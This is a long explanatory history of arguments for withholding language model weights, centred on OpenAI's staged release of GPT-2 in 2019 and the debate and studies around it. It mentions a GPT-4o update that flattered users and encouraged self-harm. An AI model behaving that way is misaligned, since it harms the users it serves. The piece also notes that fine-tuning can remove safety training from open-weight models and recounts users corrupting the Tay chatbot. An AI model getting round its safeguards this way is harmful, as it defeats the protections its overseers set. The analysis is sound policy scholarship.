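# Reasons given for withholding language model weights, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the LLaMA leak in 2023

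## Model weights and the choice of how to release them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and its developer has to decide who may hold a copy. Most of the difference between a good model and a poor one lies in the weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it without the developer. Since 2019 several developers have withheld weights, saying that other people would misuse them, but the kind of misuse they warn about has changed. OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, cited fake news and spam when it withheld the weights of GPT-2 in February 2019. From the middle of 2023 the leading argument for restriction was biological weapons.

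### What the weights are

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. To write a paragraph, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the model. Web text includes news reports, product reviews, summaries, and questions with their answers, so a program that continues such text well can produce all of these to some degree without separate training for each. This generality also makes it hard to remove the capacity for misuse, because continuing a false headline takes the same ability as continuing a true one.

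The calculation runs through layers of simple connected units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between two units. During training, the program predicts the next word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developer stops training and saves the numbers. Researchers also call these numbers parameters, and a model's parameter count is how many it has.

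GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion. Parameter count is a rough guide to ability, since the larger models in a family generally write better text. Between 2019 and 2023, people used it as shorthand for how powerful and how worrying a model was. It has since become a less reliable guide. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from training after the first, general stage and from extra computing when the model is used.

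Parameter counts also indicate the hardware needed to store and run a model. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. The full GPT-2 takes up a little more than five gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

Training a language model costs far more than copying its weights. One later estimate puts GPT-2's computing cost at about $43,000, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system today at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending for the price of the download.

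### Who gets a copy

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four options cover most of the history of language models.

| Option | Where the weights are | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | With the developer | Read whatever the developer publishes about the model | Gopher (DeepMind) |
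| Hosted access | With the developer | Send text in and get text back, under the developer's rules | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Weights for approved researchers | With the developer and on the researchers' machines | Run, inspect and alter the model, under a licence | The first LLaMA (Meta) |
| Weights for all | Anywhere | Run, inspect and alter the model without asking | R1 (DeepSeek) |

Developers provide hosted access through a web page or a programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own products. Some also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights.

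Giving weights only to approved researchers falls between hosting and full release, and it depends on every recipient keeping the file private. Solaiman thought this was a useful barrier but an unreliable technical control, because researchers share within their own circles and the developer cannot tell whether someone has passed the weights on. Leaks can also disrupt plans to widen access gradually. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

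Solaiman counts staged release as a separate level, though it is a matter of timing. The developer publishes a family of models over months, smallest first, and checks for harm between releases.

People often call a model "open source" when anyone can download its weights, but the term usually implies more than that, so "open weights" is more exact. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who release weights this way keep back their training code and data, and that some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. The difference matters little for misuse, because a licence does not stop a fraudster who already has the weights.

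### What changes once the weights are out

Publishing a model's weights has consequences that publishing a paper or offering a hosted service does not, because it gives other people a working model that the developer no longer controls. Readers of a scientific paper learn the method but must still find the data, computers and people to train the model. Users of a hosted service receive only the model's output.

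Developers cannot recall copies of a model's weights after releasing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that year and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can ask the sites that distribute a model to take it down. Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. Developers also cannot make users install a corrected version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*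 (2026) therefore has no recall step for a model found to be too dangerous after release, and can offer only defence in the wider world at that point.

A developer that publishes its weights also loses sight of what people do with the model. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, described how hosting a model lets the developer enforce rules on its use. OpenAI prohibited certain uses of GPT-3, such as targeted political advertising. Because every request passed through its servers, the company could watch for violations and cut off the customers responsible. A developer cannot enforce rules this way once it has published the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that how much the developer can monitor depends on where people run the model. The developer cannot see use on a private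 computer, but some companies run open models for others as a business, and a developer might arrange some monitoring with them.

Fine-tuning is the remaining difference, and its importance has grown. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, which adjusts its weights to change its style, subject or behaviour at a much lower cost than training from scratch. OpenAI's 2019 post described a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews that could write reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, so it had no safety training to remove. The worry was that a spammer could fine-tune it to write better spam.

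Later developers fine-tuned their models to decline harmful requests and added filters to catch what got through. Anyone with the weights can reverse the safety training with more fine-tuning and run the model without the filter, which is separate software. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the work burdensome. Removing dangerous material from the training data before training appears to help most. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may also leave the model without some useful knowledge.

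Kapoor and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can also weaken its safeguards. In that case, however, the developer receives the fine-tuning data and can end the customer's access.

People want open weights for some of the same reasons that the weights are hard to control. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later, even if the company has retired the hosted version, or study toxic speech with an unfiltered model. Speakers of a language the developer ignored can train the model to handle it. Keeping weights private gives up these benefits and leaves a handful of large companies to decide which uses are acceptable. Solaiman considered this concentration of control one of the most prominent arguments for wider access.

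### What withholding can buy

Refusing to publish a model rarely stops others from eventually developing the same abilities. OpenAI conceded in 2019 that other researchers had the skill to reproduce its results. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

The benefit of withholding a model therefore depends partly on whom it delays. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) doubted that limits on the spread of code could ever work completely, because well-funded and determined attackers can turn to espionage. They were more hopeful about limiting access for people with fewer means. "Deepfakes", videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body, began to circulate in late 2017. Reddit and other sites cracked down on them after heavy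 press coverage, and Brundage and colleagues thought this had likely slowed the technique's spread among less sophisticated users at least somewhat. If they were right, withholding a model should do more against a small-time fraudster than against a government running a propaganda campaign, and the early lists of feared harms included both.

Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. The usual comparison is with computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes once a fix is ready. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accepted that publication helps both attackers and defenders, and asked which it helps more. The answer depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have made the same discovery themselves. Disclosing software flaws often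 helps defenders more, but Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had adopted this conclusion without checking that it held for their own field.

It probably holds less well for machine-written text. A software patch closes the same hole on every computer that installs it, but nothing comparable corrects a reader who believes a false story. Brundage and colleagues expected people to be much harder to secure against manipulation than computers against intrusion. But they also partly credited the good filters built by email providers for making spam less of a problem than it might have been. Such defences act on the message rather than the tool that wrote it, so they don't require control over who holds the weights. A delay could give platforms time to build more of them, if they tried.

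All of this holds only if the weights would have helped the attacker. The main dispute of 2023 and 2024 became the weights' "marginal risk", meaning how much they add to what an attacker can already do with hosted models, older tools and cheap human labour.

### Open publication and its first doubters in 2018

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) describes very strong norms in machine learning in favour of sharing data, algorithms and models as well as papers. Researchers shared their work to spread its benefits across society and to let others criticise it and build on it. According to Brundage and colleagues, those who withheld results usually did so for intellectual property reasons, such as to avoid being beaten by a rival. Withholding results to protect the public was a much less familiar idea.

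Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observed in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a set of ethical principles, contained a conflict between openness and prudence. One principle is that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", and another is that restricting access is prudent when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety.

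Brundage and 25 colleagues from universities, think tanks, a digital rights group and OpenAI had published the fullest case for caution in February 2018. Their work grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford. They considered only deliberate misuse of technology that already existed or might plausibly arrive within five years.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, bases much of its argument on the cost of labour. A "spear phishing" message, which tricks a particular person into giving up money or a password, works better than a mass mailing, but somebody has to research the victim and write convincingly. Attackers therefore have to trade quality against quantity. Software that did the research and writing would make that trade-off less severe. More people could mount such attacks, each could mount more of them, and people who had not been worth the effort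 to attack would become worthwhile targets. The paper applies the same reasoning to propaganda written for the readers most likely to believe it. These were forecasts illustrated with invented scenarios, and there was little evidence from real attacks at the time to test them against.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) raised questions for study about publication but proposed no rule. Its questions included whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, delay publication, or share the work only with organisations they trust. Another was whether a central provider could let customers use a capability without giving them its technical details, which is close to what OpenAI did with GPT-3 two years later. The paper also warned against citing misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than safety requires, "when the real motivation is about corporate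 competitiveness". Critics have voiced the same suspicion about AI companies ever since. Three of the paper's authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, also signed the GPT-2 post a year later.

OpenAI made its own statement in 2018 in its Charter, which sets out its principles. The Charter is mostly about artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Near the end, OpenAI says that it currently publishes most of its research but expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards will matter more. The sentence doesn't specify a harm or a threshold, so an outsider could not have used it to predict which model OpenAI would withhold, or why. Less than a year later, OpenAI quoted the sentence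 to explain why it would not release GPT-2.

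## February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the weights

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a blog post and a technical paper. It released a small version with 117 million parameters but withheld the full model, with 1.5 billion, because it feared misuse. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, wrote there in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that this was the first time an AI laboratory had refused to open its work for safety reasons. Many researchers objected to the decision, and the argument soon drew more attention than the model.

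### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, in roughly the same style. OpenAI typed in two sentences about the theft of a train carriage carrying nuclear material in Cincinnati, and the model produced a news report that included a statement from an invented Energy Secretary. *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) printed the result. Given another prompt, about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model wrote a story about an evolutionary biologist named Jorge Pérez and kept his name the same throughout.

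At the time, keeping a name consistent in generated text was an achievement. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe (2019), a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, recalled searching the output of an earlier dialogue system in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible. Lowe found the unicorn story incredible by comparison, regardless of how many attempts it took.

OpenAI said it had picked its GPT-2 samples by hand and that a good one usually took a few tries. On subjects that come up often in the 8 million web pages of training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, the model wrote something reasonable about half the time. On technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. It also repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

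How big an advance GPT-2 was depends on the test. In LAMBADA, a program has to supply a word that depends on a long stretch of earlier text. Researchers score it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the program is choosing between. GPT-2 lowered the record from 99 to 8.6, while people score 1 or 2. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, however, it only lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.5, and one researcher remarked sarcastically on Twitter that a gain of 0.8 had made the model dangerous.

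Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, uses that tweet to illustrate a general problem. AI usually improves in small steps, so a laboratory that wants to withhold the first risky model has trouble identifying it. The LAMBADA result is probably the more relevant of the two to fake news, because a false article has to stay coherent over several paragraphs. But Google's Transformer-XL, the closest rival, had no published LAMBADA perplexity, so the size of GPT-2's lead was uncertain.

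### What OpenAI withheld, and the harms it named

OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger models, the training code and the dataset. It published the small model, code for generating text with it, and the paper. Withholding the dataset did not hide much, because OpenAI explained how it had made it. It had collected web pages from Reddit links that other users had given a score of at least three. The small model's licence asked people to use it responsibly and to label its output. Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce these terms.

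The company listed four malicious uses that it could imagine for models of this kind:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of other people online
- automated production of abusive or fake social media posts
- automated production of spam and phishing messages

OpenAI added that there might be other malicious uses it could not yet foresee. In the same post, it described its concern as "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

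OpenAI had much better evidence for some of the misuses it listed than for others. Its samples showed that the model could write fake news, and its experiment with Amazon reviews suggested that a fraudster could produce fake ratings to order. It offered no comparable evidence for impersonation or phishing. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the company had not done enough experiments to justify listing each misuse, and gave impersonation as the example.

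All the harms that OpenAI named came from people reading the text and believing it or being worn down by it. Biological weapons were not among them. OpenAI mentioned biotechnology once, alongside cybersecurity, as a field that had long debated how to publish research that others might misuse, and it hoped AI researchers would have a similar debate. The Cincinnati sample was a made-up story about stolen nuclear material, but nobody suggested that GPT-2 could help anyone steal such material or use it for terrorism.

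### The reasoning behind the decision

OpenAI began by arguing that software was making it cheaper to deceive people. Programs could already fake images, audio and video, and GPT-2 did something similar for text. Political groups were already using fake accounts and paid teams to harass people online. A model that wrote fluently on any subject would let them produce more content, and fine-tuning would let them control what it wrote.

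Several experts were unimpressed by this. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that people could easily create fake news without AI (*An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news*, 2019). Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, joked that every new human might also spread conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Both had a point that people could already spread falsehoods without AI, but OpenAI's claim was that a model would make this cheaper. Lowe noted that governments already hired thousands of people to write slanted comments, and argued that a good enough model would spare others that expense. The 2018 report on malicious use had also described the risk in terms of labour.

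It is unclear how much work GPT-2 would have saved a propagandist. If half of its articles fail even on familiar subjects, someone has to read them all and discard the bad ones. Producing one usable article then means reading two instead of writing one, which is useful but far from free. A spammer could perhaps skip the reading, since a mass mailing needs only a few replies. OpenAI did not estimate these savings, or how much of a disinformation campaign's spending goes to writing rather than to running accounts and finding an audience.

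OpenAI argued that withholding the weights would at first limit the full model to organisations able to train their own copy. It also thought that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole, so it tried to delay the spread of one model without planning to stop the research.

The delay was supposed to give researchers time to discuss publication, governments time to start measuring what AI systems could do, and the public time to learn to be more sceptical of text online. OpenAI promised to discuss the decision again in six months but did not name a defence that it expected anyone to finish by then, which is the weakest part of its case.

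OpenAI also wanted to start changing publication norms, a reason that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and said that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms in some areas. Shevlane's interviews suggest that this reason mattered a lot inside the company. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said OpenAI wanted to withhold the model partly because of misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". Cameron thought norms would take years to change, so it made sense to start before new ones were urgently needed, even if doing so looked like a joke.

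The same interviews show that the fear of misuse was real. In 2018, colleagues and others who saw early samples told Cameron not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model to generate false stories about Theresa May and Brexit and was startled by how much it had improved. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about Transformer-XL that listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. Cameron expected Google to release its work in the normal way and wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first. The interviewees had a reputation to protect, but their recollections fit the tentative wording of OpenAI's original post.

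### "Too dangerous to release"

Most people heard a simpler version of OpenAI's reasons. The day after the announcement, the Independent published Cockburn (2019) under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. In the passages the article quotes, OpenAI says that it had concerns about large language models and was therefore releasing only a smaller version, not that the model was too dangerous to release.

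The headline has some basis, since OpenAI did refuse to release a model because of possible misuse, but it presents a worry about where text generators were heading as a finding about GPT-2. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives said they had not meant to suggest that they knew GPT-2 to be dangerous. They were not certain that it was safe, and were thinking mainly of text generators in general. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the technology could be used for propaganda if it matured, which might take one or two years. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* quotes Clark as saying that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm", though two or three more years of progress might change that.

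Kahn's Bloomberg article reported this accurately, saying only that OpenAI had held back its most powerful versions because people might use them for disinformation. Still, OpenAI bears some of the blame for the headlines. The Next Web describes an email sent to selected journalists under embargo, half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models. Combining the two subjects made them easy to confuse.

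The confusion shaped the dispute that followed. Anyone could refute the headline by showing that GPT-2 wrote nonsense, which OpenAI had already admitted it often did. But refuting the headline did not settle whether a laboratory should practise caution on a model that was only a little worrying.

### Whether awareness is a defence

Zhang's article argued for release by dividing risky technologies into destructive ones, which act on the physical world, and deceptive ones, which act on people's minds. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so the only defence is to restrict materials and knowledge. But people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Stalin had enemies removed from photographs when few people knew this could be done. Today even schoolchildren can use Photoshop, but it has done society relatively little harm because everyone knows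 about it. Zhang expected the same to happen with machine-written text, and thought that open models would spread the knowledge faster than a research paper could.

Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too weak to be useful to a malicious person. In the sample story OpenAI featured, the unicorns have a single horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. The silly prompt could hide other mistakes, since nonsense fits well in a story about talking unicorns. Zhang first argued that the unselected samples were noticeably worse than the chosen ones, but had been looking at the wrong page of output. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected samples were much closer to the chosen ones.

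Later that year, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell ran a test closer to real misuse. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019), Mitchell prompted a half-size version of GPT-2 with the false claim that vaccines cause autism. After several runs, it produced an articulate passage of medical misinformation with links to two real scientific papers, neither about vaccines or autism. The passage also contradicted itself partway through. Mitchell thought the "too dangerous" headline was overwrought, but began to understand why OpenAI had hesitated. An anti-vaccine campaigner could have used most of the passage after deleting a sentence, so Zhang's judgement that the output was unusable seems to understate the risk.

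Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was astroturfing, or faking public support. When the US Federal Communications Commission was deciding whether to drop its net neutrality rules, it received many fake comments supporting the repeal. People spotted them because their wording was almost the same. A language model could write every comment differently, at little more cost than copying a template.

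Zhang's defence doesn't work well against this. A reader may doubt every individual comment and still come away thinking that most people hold a certain view, and a reader who doubts all comments equally will dismiss real people too. Zelikman saw drawbacks in some other remedies. Checking users' identities would end anonymity, relying only on trusted contacts would produce echo chambers, and longer posts would keep out machine-written text only until the machines improved. Zelikman also argued that text was harder to treat with suspicion than photographs, because people use it to tell each other almost everything.

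The net neutrality case also supports the other side. Somebody faked that support without a language model, and by Zelikman's account the commission still cited it to justify its decision. A model would only have made the faker harder to catch. That danger is narrower than a flood of fake news, but more specific than anything on OpenAI's list.

Zelikman conceded that delay had limited value. Someone would probably put a comparable model online within a few months, and the governments and large companies with the most to gain could build their own. Zelikman hoped that lawmakers would use the interval, but knew of no length of time in which they could be relied on to do so. The remaining argument for delay was OpenAI's own argument about precedent, that it is better to work out the rules on a case where little is at stake. Zhang's position was closer to Zelikman's than their titles suggest,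 since he accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, as long as OpenAI committed itself to a release date.

They also agreed that some things should stay restricted. Zhang's examples of destructive technology included lab-engineered viruses and instructions for making bacteria resistant to antibiotics. So in 2019 Zhang, one of the clearest opponents of withholding GPT-2, accepted the principle behind the later argument for withholding weights because of the risk of biological weapons.

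### Whom the delay would hold back

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped to develop the methods behind models like GPT-2 and had been warning about their misuse. The day after OpenAI's post, he published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), which estimated the cost of training a copy. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so it would need about eighty for a month. Renting them at the time would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice as much after mistakes. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and train the copy for around $20,000, plus some extra for errors.

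These sums are rough, but a foreign government could easily afford them, and Howard considered election interference by such a government the most likely serious misuse. Meanwhile, volunteers and small organisations that might have used the full model to detect and answer propaganda would have to do without it.

Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar complaint. According to VentureBeat, Anandkumar thought withholding the model would hurt the students and researchers with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious people from rebuilding it. Both can be true only if the attackers have more money than the students. Governments do, but many ordinary fraudsters don't, so the objection is a much stronger answer to OpenAI's concern about disinformation than to its concern about spam.

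Howard also saw some merit in the delay. In computer security, a "zero-day" is an attack on a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix, and Howard did not want AI researchers to start treating such surprises as normal. He thought a couple of months of warning had some value, because people rarely prepare for a threat until they have seen it. But keeping the model closed would also leave the people affected with fewer defences and less understanding, and Howard said he did not know which was worse.

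### The missing risk assessment

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized how OpenAI handled the decision but took no position on whether it should have released the model. It objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a serious risk assessment, and had let a few journalists try the full model while keeping academics out. Outsiders could not tell how capable the model was, study the risks or look for remedies. EFF also feared that other companies would follow OpenAI's example and that open research would give way to an arms race between corporations.

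EFF was right about the lack of evidence, as Clark's later admission confirms. It was also right to object to the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, because fake news has no manufacturer to repair the flaw and OpenAI had set a date for more discussion but none for release. But EFF went too far in saying that no finite delay could reduce the risk. Email providers and social media companies could have used a few months to improve their filters, although OpenAI had not announced any arrangement for them to do so.

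Others suspected that OpenAI just wanted publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, called the decision an irresponsible publicity stunt. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, noted on Twitter that journalists had been given early access and concluded that OpenAI had deliberately hyped the story. Lowe, who knew many of the people involved and believed they were sincere, conceded that outsiders could not rule out this motive. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, and attention probably helped it raise money. But wanting attention would not weaken the argument about cheap deception, and Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had expected an awful reaction.

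EFF demanded that OpenAI give academics the full model. This would have let outsiders check the claims of danger without putting the weights on the open web, though with some risk of a leak. At a public panel that month, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said the company had been cautious because it was not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad. They said it was considering a partnership scheme to give vetted researchers and companies access.

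## May to November 2019: what OpenAI measured before releasing GPT-2

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after first declining to release it. In the meantime, it released the intermediate sizes one at a time and gathered evidence on whether anyone was preparing to misuse the model, whether readers believed its text, whether extremists could adapt it, and whether software could detect its text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports most of the results. Nine of the paper's fifteen authors worked at OpenAI, so the company was largely assessing its own decision, but outside researchers ran the studies of readers and of extremist text.

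### Four sizes in nine months

In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its decision again after six months. In May, it announced a staged release, to give people time to discuss each model's effects on society before the next one appeared.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters, first count | Parameters, corrected count | What OpenAI published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
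| May | 345 million | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | The first version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a stronger detector |

The two columns of counts describe the same four models. OpenAI made an error in its original counts, so documents from early 2019 give lower numbers for the three smaller models than later documents do.

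OpenAI thought that the model it released in May was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full version, and that many groups could already train something like it. It said it also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help the model needed, what good uses people wanted it for, and what experts suspected about uses that nobody could observe. It did not say how it weighed these factors, and it admitted it was still unsure about some of them.

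OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, and no standard existed for how long this should take. Solaiman noted in 2023 that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to the larger models, which partly met EFF's demand. By August it had four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Each negotiated its own terms, but OpenAI's template set conditions that were unusual for academic work. A partner had to report on its work every four weeks and submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds, so on paper it could not block a result merely for being embarrassing.

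### The search for people planning misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest consisted of people with few skills and little money, such as pranksters and amateur ideologues. Their example of what this group could do was the attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users fed Tay offensive phrases until it began posting offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. GPT-2 did not learn from its users, so they could not corrupt it this way, but they could give it malicious prompts.

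People in the middle tier could code well enough to build a tool, such as a program that fills forums with spam. Hobbyists had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord, where some malicious groups also organised. The top tier consisted of what security specialists call "advanced persistent threats", well-funded groups with long-term aims, including those working for governments. Solaiman and colleagues thought this tier had the most reason and resources to misuse GPT-2.

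OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, and a few who said they planned to, but nobody sharing malicious code. Those who discussed misuse showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought the press coverage of OpenAI's announcement in February had prompted the discussion, which had died down by mid-May.

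By November, forum users had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing it. One obstacle was that the model could not reliably produce convincing messages without a person checking them, so it saved an attacker less labour than the February post had implied.

Solaiman and colleagues did not expect this obstacle to last. They worried that somebody would build a simple public service for producing synthetic text in bulk, and compared it to an earlier app for making deepfakes and to LOIC, an earlier program that lets people with no technical skill help flood a website with traffic until it fails. They called such a service a substantial threat but could not predict when it would appear.

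OpenAI could learn little about the top tier of attackers from its monitoring. Government propagandists do not need to ask for advice on a public forum, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups might be working with language models unobserved. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but did not say for what purpose. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering these attackers and largely left that to governments and specialist companies.

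This was a serious gap, because disinformation campaigns were central to OpenAI's original argument. Solaiman and colleagues also expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers of attackers. OpenAI could therefore observe, and hope to delay, attackers it now considered less threatening than it had feared, but it had little ability to observe or influence the most capable ones.

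### How believable readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their early surveys, the model continued a real New York Times article from its opening. The researchers generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger models and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found text from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and text from the two largest models credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the newspaper's own articles.

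Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection, because picking the best outputs by hand is closer to how a small propaganda team would work than to how a spammer would. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of a Times report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace each read one story.

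Each reader rated the story from 1 to 4 for how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The first increase was statistically significant but the second, about 0.06 of a point per question on the four-point scale, was not.

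Readers often excused the mistakes they noticed. Some said a story lacked sources or had its facts wrong but rated it credible anyway because the events seemed plausible. Accuracy ratings differed more between models than did ratings for believability or clarity, but believability mattered more to readers than accuracy, which helps to explain why the overall scores were so close. Other readers were less forgiving, including one who complained that a story from the 355-million model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected that a story was fake news, but none said a machine might have written it.

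In November, OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The 774-million-parameter version was already public, so the added risk depended on how much more a propagandist could do with the larger one, which by this measure was very little.

The argument is sound, but it depends on the baseline. In August, OpenAI had said that the high credibility of GPT-2's text made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it still released the 774-million-parameter model. Three months later it used that model as the baseline, and similar evidence became a reason for release. A developer that compares each model only with the last one it published can add a lot of risk over several releases without ever deciding whether the total is acceptable.

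The averages may also hide an advantage in the full model's best output, which would matter most to a propagandist who selects text by hand. The full model received perfect ratings from 19 of its 200 readers and the 774-million-parameter model from 14, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the larger model differed mainly in its best output. But the difference between 19 and 14 could easily be due to chance. Kreps and McCain expected that a larger sample would make the gap in the averages statistically significant, but a significant gap can still be small. They also ran the surveys for the three models one after another, so part of any difference could come from who happened to answer or from the news at the time.

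After GPT-2's full release, Kreps, McCain and Brundage reported in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) that people were largely unable to tell the model's text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. This weakens the fear that fake articles would change readers' minds, but propaganda can have other aims. In their account for Brookings, the researchers point out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation during the 2016 US election, was trying to entrench existing attitudes. Another tactic is to produce so much noise that people stop listening. A survey in which each person reads one story can't measure either effect.

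### Fine-tuning on extremist writing

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce text expressing a particular ideology. They collected four sets of writing, from right-wing extremists, jihadist Islamists, Marxist-Leninists and anarchists, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. Then they gave all four copies openings such as "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and compared the continuations.

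Each model picked up the vocabulary and themes of its source. The Marxist-Leninist version produced text about reactionary politics and the working-class movement, and the anarchist version produced text about inequality. To go beyond their own impressions, the researchers listed the most distinctive words in each set of outputs and used software to sort the outputs by topic. The topics mostly matched the ideologies, although in one version of the test the right-wing topic was hard to make out.

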